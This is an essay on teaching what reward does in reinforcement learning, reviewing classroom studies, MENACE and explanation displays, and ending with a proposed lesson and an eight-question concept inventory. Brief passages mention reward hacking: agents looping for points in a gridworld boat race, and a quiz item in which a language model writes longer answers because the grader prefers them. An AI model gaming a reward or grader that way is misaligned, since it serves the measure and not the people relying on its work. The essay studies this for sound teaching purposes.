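In the last set of experiments, people trained programs that actually learned from their feedback. Some programs treated feedback as evidence about which action was correct. Others treated it as reward to maximize, either by Q-learning or by planning. Participants taught both kinds to stay on the path, but they had far more success getting the programs that treated feedback as evidence into the house. The reward maximizers collected praise along the way instead, and participants did not respond by praising them less. The difference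 remained when the programs never explored at random, and when the screen showed preschool children instead of dogs. The maximizers could still be taught, because a simulated teacher that saved its reward for arrival and punished steps backwards or into the garden could train every type of program.

None of these programs used a policy gradient, but walking in circles raises the return, so the average REINFORCE update would favour it too. Training similarly favoured stepping back and forth over one tile in the boat race from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Many students who choose the rewards for a gridworld themselves will probably create such a loop by accident. The agent will then pace back and forth collecting points, and it will look greedy. Students could easily take this as proof of the striving account, but a table of action preferences that contains no reward predictions can produce the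 same pacing.

Negative reward is ambiguous as well. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, Thomaz and Breazeal found that a trainer who gives negative reward may mean both that the last action was bad and that the agent should now put things right. They built a virtual cook that responded to negative reward by undoing its last action, and it learned with fewer failures than with the standard method. A designer has to program this response, because the plain update only makes the last action less likely.

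### Showing the agent's forecasts

If observers misread behaviour, a teacher might show them the numbers behind it. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested this on 124 people, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. In their game, a tank chooses which of four objects on a map to attack, 14 times. It gains points for harming enemies and loses them for harm to itself or its friends. The tank had learned with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. For each object, it predicted six kinds of reward separately, such as reward for damaging an enemy fort, and it attacked the object with the highest total.

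Participants predicted each attack and then saw what the tank did. All four groups could see the score. One group saw nothing else, one also saw bars showing the agent's forecasts, one also saw heat maps of what those forecasts were most sensitive to, and one saw both the bars and the heat maps. At the end, each participant described how the agent worked, and the researchers graded the description.

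People who saw both displays scored about 23 points higher than people who saw neither, on a scale where four main ideas were worth 25 points each. One of these ideas was that the agent acts to maximize its score. Of the 46 people who wrote this, 36 had seen the bars. About half of all participants saw the bars, so roughly three in five of those who saw them wrote this idea, compared with one in six of those who didn't. This difference alone would raise the average score by about ten points.

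The answer is fair for this tank, which does compare forecasts of reward and pick the highest. For a REINFORCE agent, the same answer would confuse what training searches for with what the policy computes. The marks therefore measure how closely people matched the designers' description of one agent, which the striving account happens to suit quite well. They don't show that such bars improve people's understanding of reinforcement learning in general.

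The bars did let some people discover a fault that they could not have seen in the tank's behaviour. The tank seemed never to attack a friend when it had a choice, but its forecasts included heavy losses from hitting friends, even for attacks on enemies, because they still reflected random attacks it had made during training. Only eight people noticed, all of whom had seen the bars. One of them interpreted this correct information as an emotion, writing that the AI appeared to be afraid.

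Better descriptions did not reliably bring better predictions. The agent ignored an enemy tank unless it was the only enemy, and people who saw the bars did better at the three decisions with a tank on the map. At three other decisions, people with both displays predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. No group improved over the 14 decisions. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in the same experiment, people who saw the bars found the task more mentally demanding than people who saw only heat maps. People with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

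### Icons, captions and counters

These studies support few conclusions about screen design. The table separates the effects researchers measured from those one can only infer.

| On the screen | What viewers may conclude | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A human-like figure | The agent has human motives | Hilpert and colleagues suspect this but did not compare icons |
| Questions about its "brain" or "goals" | It must have a goal | Suspected for "brain", inferred for "goals" |
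| A running reward counter | The agent is working for the number | Inferred; everyone in the tank experiment saw a score |
| Bars of forecast reward | The agent picks whatever promises most reward | Measured by Anderson and colleagues, for an agent that does so |
| Bars of action probabilities | The longest bar marks the best-paid action | Inferred |
| Parameter changes after each reward | Reward changes the policy | Inferred |

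Only about one in six people who saw a score without forecast bars wrote that the tank maximized it. This is weak evidence that a reward counter does little harm by itself, since people may believe things they don't write down. A counter beside the figure could still look like a payment or a remark addressed to the agent, especially to viewers who think of reward as a message. It seems safer to put the counter in a separate panel labelled "training program", next to the update that uses it, and to remove the panel when the policy is frozen.

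Bars showing forecast reward suit a Q-learner or a planner, which use forecasts to choose actions. A REINFORCE agent makes no forecasts. PPO's forecasts come from its critic, and in CoinRun the critic had learned a different proxy from the policy. Bars drawn from the critic would look like the agent's reasons for acting, even though the policy chooses the actions.

Probability bars show what a REINFORCE policy contains, but viewers can misread them too. After two rewarded pulls, the lever agent's bar for left is at 82%. A student may take this for the chance of getting a token, although the left lever drops one every time. With the tied arms A and B, long training moves the bars to about 93% and 7%, even though both arms give the same reward. Labeling the bar "chance of pulling A" and printing the reward separately would help viewers distinguish the agent's choices from the rewards.

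A display of parameter changes matches the selection account most closely, because viewers can see the reward arrive, the numbers change and the next choice follow from the new numbers. In a frozen run, the numbers stay still while the agent keeps pulling. Some students will probably see a jump after each reward as a flash of pleasure, so the caption matters here too. "The update made left more likely" describes the event without adding a feeling that nobody has observed, as "the agent liked that" would.

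It is hard to say how much difference such wording makes. In the tank experiment, the tutorial introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of the score it would receive. People who later wrote that the tank was maximizing its score may have got the idea from that sentence as much as from the bars.

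## Classroom evidence on demonstrations

What students learn from a classroom demonstration also depends on the teacher, the task and, usually, a test. No published trial seems to have asked students whether a trained agent acts to get reward, shown them a demonstration and then asked again. Researchers have evaluated several reinforcement learning lessons, but they mostly measured whether students could define reinforcement learning, felt familiar with it or enjoyed the lesson. There is better evidence on physics demonstrations and on lessons about natural selection, where learners also tend to explain results by purpose rather than selection.

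### Training a school bus

In *ARtonomous*, Dietz, Tarrow and colleagues (2022) gave 15 students aged 11 to 14 a tablet app for training a virtual school bus to follow a route. Each student had one 90-minute session by video call, and all had programmed before and had some experience with robotics. A five-minute animation introduced reinforcement learning, first with the training of a dog and then with a robot. The students tested the bus, looked for mistakes and chose a practice track to correct them, three times in all. They then wrote code for what the bus should do at its stops.

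The bus learned by PPO, so these children worked with a policy-gradient agent, but they didn't see its updates. The app showed the path and total reward of each attempt. Because real training takes hours, the researchers had trained a bus in advance for each sequence of practice tracks a student could choose, and loaded the matching one.

At the end, 14 of the 15 students described reinforcement learning as an agent learning from rewards, penalties or experience. Eleven mentioned an agent that chooses an action and then gets a reward or penalty. But when they described how they had used it in the session, only three mentioned problems in the model, rewards or penalties, or improvement through training. Most just said they had trained a robot to navigate. This may be partly because they had chosen tracks and never set a reward. Their answers still suggest that students can repeat a definition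 without using it to explain what they have just done.

Four students also described their own coding as reinforcement learning because they ran the code, saw what went wrong and changed it. They were revising a plan to reach a goal they understood, which is very different from what PPO does to a network.

The marking scheme could not have detected the striving account, because it looked only for a reward or penalty and a changed outcome. One 12-year-old, whose definition contained everything the researchers were looking for, said that the agent gets points so that it can "try to do the right thing next time". A 13-year-old gave the example of a student who skips homework, gets punished, and does it the next day because of the punishment. This example also has both elements, but the student remembers the punishment and wants to avoid another, and the bus doesn't need to do either.

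In another question, which came closer to what the gridworld demonstrations teach, students heard about a bus that followed a wide right turn and then failed when the road went into a tight left turn. All 15 students suggested a reasonable practice track. Thirteen asked for a tight turn and four for a left turn, but only two asked for a right turn leading into a left one. If the bus failed because the road changed direction, practising tight left turns alone might not fix the problem. As with the coin and the wall, several explanations fit the failure, and a class would need to test the bus on other tracks to tell them apart.

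The study had no control group and tested understanding of reinforcement learning only at the end. At the start, the researchers asked what machine learning was, and six students mentioned a machine getting better on its own. We therefore don't know how much the session added to the students' understanding, or whether the dog in the animation led some of them to think of the bus as wanting treats.

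### Pupils who play the agent

In *Jumpy* (Vielsack, Landman and Kohn, 2026), pupils act as the learning system. Two pupils share a keyboard, and each moves a cup of hot chocolate through a platform game, collecting marshmallows on the way to a flag. They aren't told how the scoring works and have to discover, for example, that one cup gets 10 points for a white marshmallow and 5 for a pink one, while the other gets the reverse, and that in later stages they lose a point for each move. After each stage, the teacher leads a discussion comparing the pupils' experience with how an AI system learns.

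The evaluation had a control group, which is rare in this field. Pupils aged 11 and 12 at an Austrian school filled in a questionnaire before and after an 80-minute workshop. The researchers could match both questionnaires for 38 pupils who had played the game and 64 who had attended workshops on programming or robotics instead. The players' self-rated familiarity with the terms "reward function", "agent" and "reinforcement learning" rose significantly more than the control group's. However, a pupil can feel familiar with "reward function" while wrongly believing that it is what the agent wants.

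The questionnaire also asked pupils about their beliefs, but the two groups had started out with different views, so Vielsack and colleagues did not compare them statistically. After the game, players disagreed more with the statement that machines learn the same way as humans. Their views also changed more than the control group's on the statement that an AI which can solve a task must understand it very well. Vielsack and colleagues don't state the direction of that change in words, but it was probably towards agreement, because they respond by recommending that lessons cover more of how AI differs from people. If so, the game may have strengthened this misconception while weakening the one about how machines learn.

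A pupil playing *Jumpy* works out what earns points and then tries to earn them, so this "agent" does strive for reward. Vielsack and colleagues acknowledge that pupils use logical thinking and change their strategy as a whole, while an AI system improves gradually over many attempts. The pupils are more like Duan and colleagues' recurrent network, which used its rewards to identify which task it was in, than like the lever agent. A teacher could use the game to introduce agents like that network, but it is a poor introduction to an agent with one parameter and no reward input.

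Other classroom studies had more participants or younger ones but did not get much closer to the question. *Learn to machine learn via games in the classroom* evaluated ArtBot, a game that includes reinforcement learning, using data from over 2,000 players and more than 160 survey responses. The data covered usage, performance and players' opinions of the game. In *How do children's perceptions of machine intelligence change*, Druga and Ko found that children aged 7 to 12 became more sceptical of some abilities of smart devices after training models and writing programs that used them. This is encouraging for hands-on lessons in general, although a child could doubt what a device can do and still believe that it wants something.

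### Labs and logs for undergraduates

In *Bridging the Gap Between Theoretical and Practical Reinforcement Learning in Undergraduate Education*, Atif and Shaikh (2025) describe adding ten programming labs to a lecture course at Habib University in Karachi. At the start, the 26 students of 2025 answered a survey about whether they had heard of reinforcement learning, how confident they felt about it and how they liked to learn. About two thirds wanted both theory and implementation, and 14 wanted a lab component. Because the students had not yet done the labs, the survey can't show what the labs taught them.

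The grades are the only evidence on learning. The average was 88.3% in 2025, compared with about 81% for the 28 students who took the course without labs in 2023. Atif and Shaikh describe the confidence intervals for the two averages as non-overlapping, but they overlap slightly (85.40 to 91.21 for 2025 and 74.38 to 87.16 for 2023). A direct test of the two averages was still statistically significant. Attributing the difference to the labs is much harder, because the two courses had different students, the syllabus had changed, and the new assignments combined coding with theory. Atif and Shaikh acknowledge that other changes may explain part of the result and plan to use standardized tests before and after future courses.

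Even a well-controlled rise in grades would be weak evidence of which account of reward students hold. The paper introduces reinforcement learning with a child learning to ride a bicycle, for whom staying upright is a positive reward and falling is a negative one. The child wants to stay upright, and a student could assume that a reinforcement learning agent wants reward in the same way, yet still write excellent code in all ten labs.

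*Q-Learning Lab*, the program with which Jueng made the pit-reward experiment, puts more of the mechanism on the screen. After every step, a panel displays the update formula with the current numbers filled in. Suppose the agent reaches the goal for the first time, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a forecast of 0 for the move it just made. The forecast rises to

$$0+0.3\,(10-0)=3.$$

On a later visit to the cell before, the agent pays the step cost of 0.1 and sees a forecast of 3 ahead, discounted by 0.95. If its forecast for that move was still 0, it becomes

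$$0+0.3\,(-0.1+0.95\times3-0)=0.825.$$

Students can follow the value of the goal as it spreads back towards the start. Jueng has found that this spread is the most common point of confusion. The program also logs all four forecasts before each move and whether the agent picked the highest or moved at random. Students export this log and analyse it themselves.

The 50-minute lesson plan starts with an untrained agent taking single steps. The class then watches it reach the goal for the first time, trains it for hundreds of episodes, varies the settings and edits the rewards. Jueng tested the lesson plan's claims about settings over ten random seeds. An agent that gives no weight to future reward, for instance, never solves the grid. But Jueng did not test any students, and says that the evaluation does not establish learning gains. Jueng plans to run a classroom study next, with tests before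 and after.

It makes sense to check that a demonstration is correct before trying it on students, and few designers of teaching tools seem to do so. But these checks can't show what students will infer. Like the tank's forecast bars, this log suits an agent that acts on forecasts, which REINFORCE does not do. A class that learns only from this program may therefore end up with a stronger version of the striving account than it started with.

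### Matchboxes and beads

Students can also carry out the training by hand. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes MENACE (Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine), a machine made of matchboxes that learns noughts and crosses. It always moves first, and it has one box for each of the 287 essentially different positions it can face. Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a move. To choose a move, someone shakes and tilts the box for the current position, and the colour of the first bead to reach the front determines the move.

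The boxes used in a game stay open until it ends. After a loss, the operator removes the chosen bead from each open box. After a draw, the operator adds one extra bead of the chosen colour to each, and after a win, three. The box for the opening move starts with four beads of each colour, while boxes for later moves start with fewer, down to one of each. The same result therefore changes the odds of late moves more than those of early moves. Michie wanted this because a late move probably had more to do with how the game ended.

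The table shows the chance that MENACE will repeat a move the next time the same position comes up. Both boxes start with three colours in equal numbers, so every move has a 33% chance at first.

| Result of the game | Opening move (12 beads) | Fourth move (3 beads) |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 7 of 15, or 47% | 4 of 6, or 67% |
| Draw | 5 of 13, or 38% | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| Loss | 3 of 11, or 27% | 0 of 2, or 0% |

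Unlike with a softmax policy, one loss can permanently remove a late move, even if that move was good and the mistake came earlier in the game.

MENACE is also closer to biological selection than REINFORCE is. Suppose a box has five beads for move A, three for B and two for C, where A and B always lead to a draw and C to a loss. On average, one game changes the numbers to 5.5, 3.3 and 1.8. The ratio of A to B stays at five to three, as in the replicator equation, whereas the softmax policy gradient would increase it. In any single machine, luck will still move the ratio. MENACE is a very good physical model of selection, but teachers should not use it to predict how a policy-gradient agent divides its choices between equally good actions.

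Michie's computer version of the machine came closer to REINFORCE. It stored the odds of each move, p/(1 − p), and multiplied them after each game. In Michie's example, a multiplier of 2 for a win turns odds of 2 to 3 into 4 to 3, so the probability rises from 40% to 57%. The program did not learn to play without mistakes in either of its first two runs against a random opponent. Michie thought the multipliers were too strong and that the machine had "jumped to premature conclusions".

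Early luck matters here as it did with the bandits. If two moves both win every time and each win doubles that move's odds, the program has about a 42% chance of never trying the other move after its first win. As with the natural gradient, the steps don't shrink as the move becomes more likely.

Michie then changed the program to compare each result with the average of past results. A draw should count as a success for a player that usually loses and as a failure for one that usually wins. With a win worth V = 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and with μ for the average of past results, the rule became

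$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times M^{\,V-\mu},$$

where M is the multiplier for that stage of the game. In log-odds, the change is (V − μ) ln M, which is reward minus baseline times a constant. So Michie was using something very like a baseline almost thirty years before Williams's paper on REINFORCE. A class that has played with the beads could use this formula as a step towards the policy gradient.

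The most useful feature of MENACE for the dispute between the two accounts is that a student does the training program's job by adding beads to the matchboxes. The matchboxes get nothing that they could enjoy or seek. Anyone who suspects that the machine wants to win can empty the boxes and see that they contain only beads.

The words used to describe the machine may undo some of this. Michie put "punished" and "rewarded" in quotation marks and explained that the moves become less or more likely. *A Matchbox Game-Learning Machine* (Gardner, 1991) described the same bead rules as a close parallel to how people teach and discipline animals and even humans. A popular classroom version, cs4fn's *Sweet Learning Computer*, plays Hexapawn, a small pawn game, with sweets as beads. When the machine loses, someone eats the sweet for the losing move. Children could easily see this as taking away a treat,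 although the sweets only record which moves remain possible.

The boxes also don't show two things that matter in larger systems. Each position has its own box, so training in one position never affects another, and the machine can't learn a proxy that carries over to new situations. Every legal move is in its box from the start, which may confirm the belief that training only picks from a list of existing options.

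Teachers have used such machines for decades, but there doesn't seem to be a controlled trial of what students learn from them. YRDSB's *Students at Whitchurch Highlands PS Learn About AI Through Physical Games* reports that children in grades 3 and 4 at an Ontario school built a MENACE and explained it to other classes. *Candy Computer*, a lesson that uses sweets, suggests that pupils discuss whether each candy or each cup becomes more intelligent as the machine improves. This is a good question for teaching the selection account, since no candy ever changes. *Using Matchboxes to Teach the Basics of Machine Learning* (2022) analyses the method's advantages, its limits and the misconceptions it might cause. *Nim like game and a machine that plays it* reports a preliminary experiment with a similar device, but the experiment examines how students' own strategies change when they play against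 the machine. Vielsack and colleagues also mention studies that used the Hexapawn machine to explore what students think of AI. It would be easy to add a before-and-after test to any of these lessons to see whether students still think the machine wants to win.

### Watching a demonstration and predicting it

Physics teachers know much more about what demonstrations achieve. *Classroom Demonstrations* (Crouch, Fagen and colleagues, 2004) compared four conditions for each of seven demonstrations in an introductory course at Harvard. Some groups of students did not see the demonstration, some watched it and heard the explanation, some wrote down a prediction before watching, and some made a prediction and discussed it with classmates. A test at the end of the semester asked students what would happen in the same physical situations and why.

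| What students did | Correct outcome | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 61% | 22% |
| Watched | 70% | 24% |
| Predicted, then watched | 77% | 30% |
| Predicted, watched and discussed | 82% | 32% |

Students who only watched a demonstration were hardly better at explaining the physics than students who had not seen it. Having students write down a prediction first took about two more minutes and clearly improved their explanations. But even after prediction and discussion, two thirds of the explanations were wrong.

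Students may also misperceive the demonstration itself. In *Role of Physics Lecture Demonstrations in Conceptual Learning* (2013), Miller, Lasry and colleagues compared what students reported seeing with what had happened and found that about one report in five was wrong. Students who had predicted the outcome were more likely to report it correctly, whether or not their prediction was right.

The advice to ask for predictions probably carries over to toy agents, since it is easy to follow and doesn't depend on physics. The gap between outcomes and explanations may be an even bigger problem here, because a student can correctly predict that the trained lever agent will pull left whether they attribute this to its parameters or to a love of tokens.

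Asking students for a prediction could also make the wrong lesson stick as firmly as the right one. Physics teachers rarely face this danger, because a well-chosen physics demonstration has one accepted explanation and the surprise leads students towards it. But suppose a class predicts that the frozen lever agent will stop when the reward stops, and then watches it carry on. The students will probably remember this well, and may wrongly remember it as proof that the agent never aimed at reward. Asking for predictions seems safer with runs where an agent that aims at reward would behave differently from one that doesn't, such as the run where the edited estimate sends a planner, but not a REINFORCE agent, to the other room.

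### Snails, storybooks and ink

Natural selection is a closer comparison because students make a very similar mistake about it. Many think that giraffes grew long necks because they needed them, or that animals adapt by trying to. The correct explanation is that some animals in a population already differ from the others, survive more often because of the difference and pass it on, without having to want the result.

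In *Addressing Undergraduate Student Misconceptions about Natural Selection with an Interactive Simulated Laboratory*, Abraham, Meir and colleagues (2009) tested a computer lab in which simulated crabs prey on snails with shells of differing thickness, and the population changes over generations. They compared undergraduates' answers to multiple-choice and open questions before and after the lab. The lab seemed to dispel some common misconceptions, especially among beginners, who had started with more of them. The researchers did not find evidence that it was as good at helping students master the principles of natural selection.

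The same problem could arise in lessons on reward. After a session with the levers, a student may notice that the teacher disapproves of the phrase "the agent wants reward" and stop writing it, but still be unable to say what an update changes or why an unrewarded pull can make the other lever more likely. The lesson would look successful on a test that only counts uses of the phrase.

Avida-ED, a teaching program from Michigan State University, lets students experiment with short computer programs that copy themselves with random errors. Programs that can perform certain logical operations get extra energy and copy themselves faster. The energy affects which programs spread, but the programs don't seek it. Reward works in much the same way on the selection account. Evaluations have generally reported that students understand evolution better after a course with Avida-ED. These evaluations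 mostly compared students before and after the course, so it is hard to separate the effect of the software from that of the rest of the teaching.

Much younger children can learn the basic idea of natural selection. Kelemen, Emmons and colleagues (2014), in *Young Children Can Be Taught Basic Natural Selection Using a Picture-Storybook Intervention*, read children aged 5 to 8 a specially written book about imaginary animals with trunks. When the insects they eat move into narrow tunnels, animals with thin trunks can still reach the insects, so these animals live longer and have more young. The book explains this step by step and avoids saying that the animals change because they need to. Afterwards, children could explain how the population had changed and apply the explanation to other imaginary animals. In the first of two experiments, the researchers tested the children again three months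 later, and the learning had lasted.

The storybook suggests that the wording and order of an explanation matter a great deal, perhaps more than an impressive display. It also suggests testing understanding with an animal that was not in the story. A class could similarly explain a new agent with different actions and payoffs. But the children had to learn only one explanation, which fit every animal in the test. The storybook therefore gives no evidence about whether learners can decide when an explanation applies, which lessons on reward require.

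Purpose-based thinking can also survive a full scientific education. In *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies* (2013), Kelemen, Rottman and Seston asked scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe." The scientists accepted more such explanations when they had to answer quickly than when they had time to think. An hour-long bandit demonstration probably won't remove students' habit of seeing purpose in an agent that moves about a grid. It may give them a second explanation to use when they stop to think, but an untimed test would measure only whether they can use it.

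Chi, Roscoe and colleagues (2012), in *Misconceived Causal Explanations for Emergent Processes*, offer a reason why such mistakes are so hard to correct. People usually explain events as stories in which someone or something acts to bring about the result. This works for the circulation of blood, which happens in stages, but not for ink spreading through water, which results from the random movements of all the molecules together. Students say that the ink molecules want to move to where there is more room. Chi and colleagues taught students directly about processes like the spreading of ink, which they call emergent, and the students then learned more about diffusion.

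REINFORCE partly fits this idea, since the direction of training appears in the average of many updates, not in any single one. Teaching students to distinguish the pattern from its parts might help them distinguish the claim that training searches for reward from the claim that the policy does. But nothing adds up the movements of the ink molecules and steers them, whereas a training program computes each update by a rule that a designer chose in order to raise reward. Students who see a purpose behind reinforcement learning are right that there is one, but they are wrong to attribute it to the policy.

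### Organisms and agents

In all of the biology lessons, a teacher can always mark "the snails grew thicker shells because they wanted to survive the crabs" as an error, because organisms do not strive to evolve. But "the agent went there to get reward" is wrong for the lever agent and a fair description of the planner, and nobody knows yet how often it is true of language models. A lesson on reward that worked as well as the storybook could therefore leave students with a simple, lasting rule that is false for some agents.

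A better comparison from biology is Turner's point that selection for fitness did not produce animals that pursue fitness. A fox chases rabbits because it wants rabbits, not to leave more offspring. Students who accept this already understand the structure of the selection account.

A person who has read about evolution could decide to have as many children as possible, and would then be aiming at roughly what selection had favoured all along. Few people do this, but the theory allows it. Similarly, a language model that has read about its own training could aim at roughly what that training rewarded. Snails can't read about the crabs that shaped their evolution, so lessons built on snails give teachers no practice with this case.

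## A lesson and a test of what it teaches

A lesson on reward has to teach an explanation together with its exceptions. One way is to follow each demonstration immediately with a run in which one change to the set-up gives a different result. The two edits of the pit reward are an earlier example of this kind of contrast. The agent went to the pit both times, but for opposite reasons, and Jueng concluded that "the contrast is more valuable than either case alone". The 90-minute lesson below is a proposal that nobody has tried with students.

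### Three pairs of runs

In the first ten minutes, the teacher introduces the lever agent and works one update by hand. The three pairs take the next 70 minutes, and the last ten are for reading a page of text.

| Run | Question before the run | Striving account | Selection account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE agent, reward stops | Will it still prefer left after 50 pulls? | No, left no longer pays | Yes, zero reward gives no update | Left on 90% of pulls |
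| Q-learner, reward stops | The same | No | No, each zero lowers the forecast for left | Alternates after 16 pulls |
| Coin always beside the wall in training | Where will it go when they are on opposite sides? | To the coin | To the wall, which has the larger weight and size | Wall, about 95% |
| Coin and wall placed independently in training | The same | To the coin | To the coin, the only reliable sign of reward | Coin, about 96% |
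| Frozen agent without reward as input, payoffs swapped | Will it move to the lever that is now better? | Yes | No, nothing it observes has changed | Stays |
| Frozen agent with its last reward as input, payoffs swapped | The same | Yes | Yes, if training taught it to use that input | Moves |

Before each run, students write down a prediction, as in the Harvard physics course. Committing to an answer seems to help partly because a wrong prediction makes the result more surprising, and people remember surprising corrections better. Students also give a reason for their prediction, since a correct prediction can come from a wrong explanation.

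The first pair uses the REINFORCE agent without a baseline and the Q-learner from the earlier bandit runs. A panel labelled "training program" shows each reward of 0 and the change it causes. The Q-learner's forecasts need their own label, well away from the reward. *AI Unplugged* (2026) describes a floor maze where each student acts out one pass of a Q-learning agent, and reports that students often confuse the agent's forecast with the reward from the environment. Afterwards, a student should be able to write something like "Whether an agent gives up an action that is no longer rewarded depends on what its training does with a reward of zero."

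The two agents in the second pair have the same starting weights, update rule and reward for reaching the coin. The only difference is where the training program puts the wall. At a learning rate of 0.1, about 300 average updates give the percentages in the table, and single runs will vary around them. The screen shows both weights and the size of each observation, so students can see that the wall had an advantage from the start. The intended lesson is that the same reward can produce an agent that follows the coin or one that follows the wall, depending on the training examples.

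The third pair uses levers that give a reward on 80% and 20% of pulls, and the teacher swaps these rates halfway through. The agent without a reward input pulls left 90% of the time throughout, so its average reward falls from 0.74 to 0.26. The other agent, the win-stay agent, gets the same average reward before and after the swap. The screen shows what each agent observes next to its parameters, which don't change. The teacher then repeats the control in which the win-stay agent always observes 1 as its last reward. Students should conclude something like "A frozen agent can react to a change in reward if it observes reward, but this does not show that it wants reward."

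The selection account correctly predicts all six runs in the table and the striving account only three, but the comparison is unfair. The selection predictions use the update rule, the training examples and the inputs, while the striving predictions use only the payoffs. After each of the three runs where the accounts disagree, the teacher should therefore ask what the agent could observe. Both accounts correctly predict the other three runs, so those runs don't help students choose between them. They are in the lesson to stop students from concluding that no agent responds to reward, or that every agent learns the wrong goal.

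A teacher who runs short of time should drop a whole pair. Dropping the second run of each pair would save more time, but it would leave only three demonstrations of agents that carry on regardless, and that lesson most needs a contrasting example.

The written sentences give students a reason to notice when a result conflicts with what they believed. Theobald (2024), in *Do reflection prompts promote children's conflict monitoring*, found that reflection prompts can help children learn from evidence that contradicts their beliefs, but may need frequent repetition. Three sentences in one lesson may therefore be too few.

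### The page at the end

The last ten minutes use a refutation text, which states a common mistake, says it is wrong and then gives the correct explanation. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies with about 10,000 participants. On average, people who read refutation texts had beliefs that were 0.37 standard deviations more accurate than those of people who read other texts on the same topics. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) had already found a moderate benefit in a smaller set of experiments.

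The effect varies widely around this average. Danielson and colleagues estimate that in a new setting it could lie between −0.53 and 1.26, so a particular text might do nothing or even harm. They tested 26 possible explanations for the variation, including the topic, the students' level and the style of the text, and none accounted for it. They note that deeply rooted ideas may need longer and more interactive teaching than a single text, which is a reason to put the runs first.

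A page about reward needs two refutations, because students who give up one general rule may adopt the opposite one. It could read:

> The training program uses reward to change the agent's parameters. What the agent then does depends on the training method, the situations it trained in and what it can observe. A trained agent does not necessarily act in order to get reward, but some agents do act on reward. Some forecast reward and choose the action with the highest forecast. Others receive their last reward as an input and use it to decide what to do next.

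Reading the page at the start would give away the answers before students make their predictions. Refutations can also introduce a mistake to people who had never made it. This could happen here, since hardly any of the observers in the robot study thought the robots wanted reward. Danielson and colleagues cite evidence that this effect is rare and usually small, so the risk doesn't seem serious enough to justify leaving out the first refutation.

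### Eight questions

To find out what the lesson teaches, a researcher needs a test on which people with different beliefs give different answers. Educators call such a test a concept inventory. *Towards Validating an Artificial Intelligence Concept Inventory for Non-Experts (AICI-NE)* (Mannila, Henry and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a multiple-choice test of core concepts in which each question has one correct answer and the wrong answers, called distractors, help identify misconceptions. The idea comes from physics. According to *What Do Visualization Instructors Want Students to Learn* (2026), the designers of the original Force Concept Inventory recommended it both for classifying students' misconceptions and for evaluating teaching.

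Existing AI inventories don't seem to fill the gap. In *Developing and Validating the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Concept Inventory*, Zhang, Perry and Lee (2024) checked their 20 questions with expert panels, interviews and 981 middle school students, but the questions cover AI in general, logic systems, machine learning in general and supervised learning. Mannila and colleagues describe their inventory as a first draft.

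The eight questions below are meant to show which of four beliefs a student holds: that every agent seeks reward, that no agent can seek reward, that agents have no goals, or that reward changes parameters with results that depend on the algorithm, the data and the inputs. Most of the questions ask for a prediction rather than a choice among these four statements, because anyone used to tests would pick the one that amounts to "it depends".

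1. A REINFORCE agent without a baseline chooses the first of three buttons 95% of the time. From now on no button earns reward, though training continues. What will it do?
   (a) Move to another button, because the first no longer pays.
   (b) Keep choosing the first about 95% of the time.
   (c) Slowly return to choosing all three equally often.
2. An agent forecasts 5 points for the left path and 3 for the right. It always takes the path with the higher forecast and corrects that forecast afterwards. Now neither path pays. What will it do?
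   (a) Go right once its forecast for left has fallen below 3.
   (b) Go left forever, because reward has built the habit.
   (c) Choose at random, because it has no goal.
3. A delivery program stores a map and an estimate of the points it will get at each address, and plans the route worth most. It usually goes to Oak Street, which pays 5. With learning switched off, an engineer changes the estimate for Elm Street from 1 to 10, but Elm Street still pays 1. Where does the program go next?
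   (a) Oak Street, because only training can change what an agent does.
   (b) Oak Street, because the program wants real points.
   (c) Elm Street, because it plans with its stored estimates.
   (d) Nobody can predict this, because programs have no goals.
4. Engineers run 100 programs, copy the ten that score most with small random changes, and repeat. No program ever receives its score. The final program sorts parcels well. What follows?
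   (a) It sorts parcels because points excite it.
   (b) It can't be aiming at points, because it never received any.
   (c) It has no aim, so it will fail on parcels it hasn't seen before.
   (d) The scores decided which programs the engineers copied, but they don't show what the final program aims at.
5. Two identical agents get the same reward for reaching a bell. One always finds the bell under a lamp. For the other, the lamp's place varies. Then both enter a room where bell and lamp are far apart. What is most likely?
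   (a) Both go to the bell, because reward fully determines what an agent does.
   (b) The first agent is more likely than the second to go to the lamp.
   (c) Both go to the lamp, because agents never learn the intended goal.
   (d) Neither goes anywhere in particular, because they decide randomly.
6. Two agents have fixed parameters, and only one of them observes its last reward. The better of two levers becomes the worse one. Which agent could change its choices in response?
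   (a) Only the one that observes its last reward.
   (b) Both, because both want reward.
   (c) Neither, because training has ended.
7. An agent has learned to reach a blue door in hundreds of different mazes. In a new maze, the designer has moved the reward to a red door, and the agent gets no sign of this. What is the best prediction?
   (a) It goes to the red door, because the reward is there.
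   (b) No prediction is possible, because programs have no goals.
   (c) It goes to the blue door.
8. A company trains a language model on scores from a grading program. In a test, the model writes that the grader will prefer a longer answer, and then gives a long one. What follows?
   (a) Like every model trained this way, it answers in order to get reward.
   (b) It can't be considering the grader, because reward only changes parameters.
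   (c) Training may have strengthened reasoning about the grader, but this answer doesn't show what the model ultimately aims at.
   (d) It has no goals, so what it wrote can't have affected the answer.

The delivery program and the copied programs use methods that are not in the lesson, and the last question is about a language model. These transfer questions matter because a familiar setting can narrow what people learn. In *A Game-Based Approach for Helping Designers Learn Machine Learning Concepts* (2020), participants learned Q-learning from a maze game, but the maze limited their idea of where else the method could apply.

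The next table shows how a student who held one belief consistently would answer.

| Question | Every agent seeks reward | No agent can | Agents have no goals | It depends (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | b | b |
| 2 | a | b | c | a |
| 3 | b | a | d | c |
| 4 | a | b | c | d |
| 5 | a | b | d | b |
| 6 | b | c | c | a |
| 7 | a | c | b | c |
| 8 | a | b | d | c |

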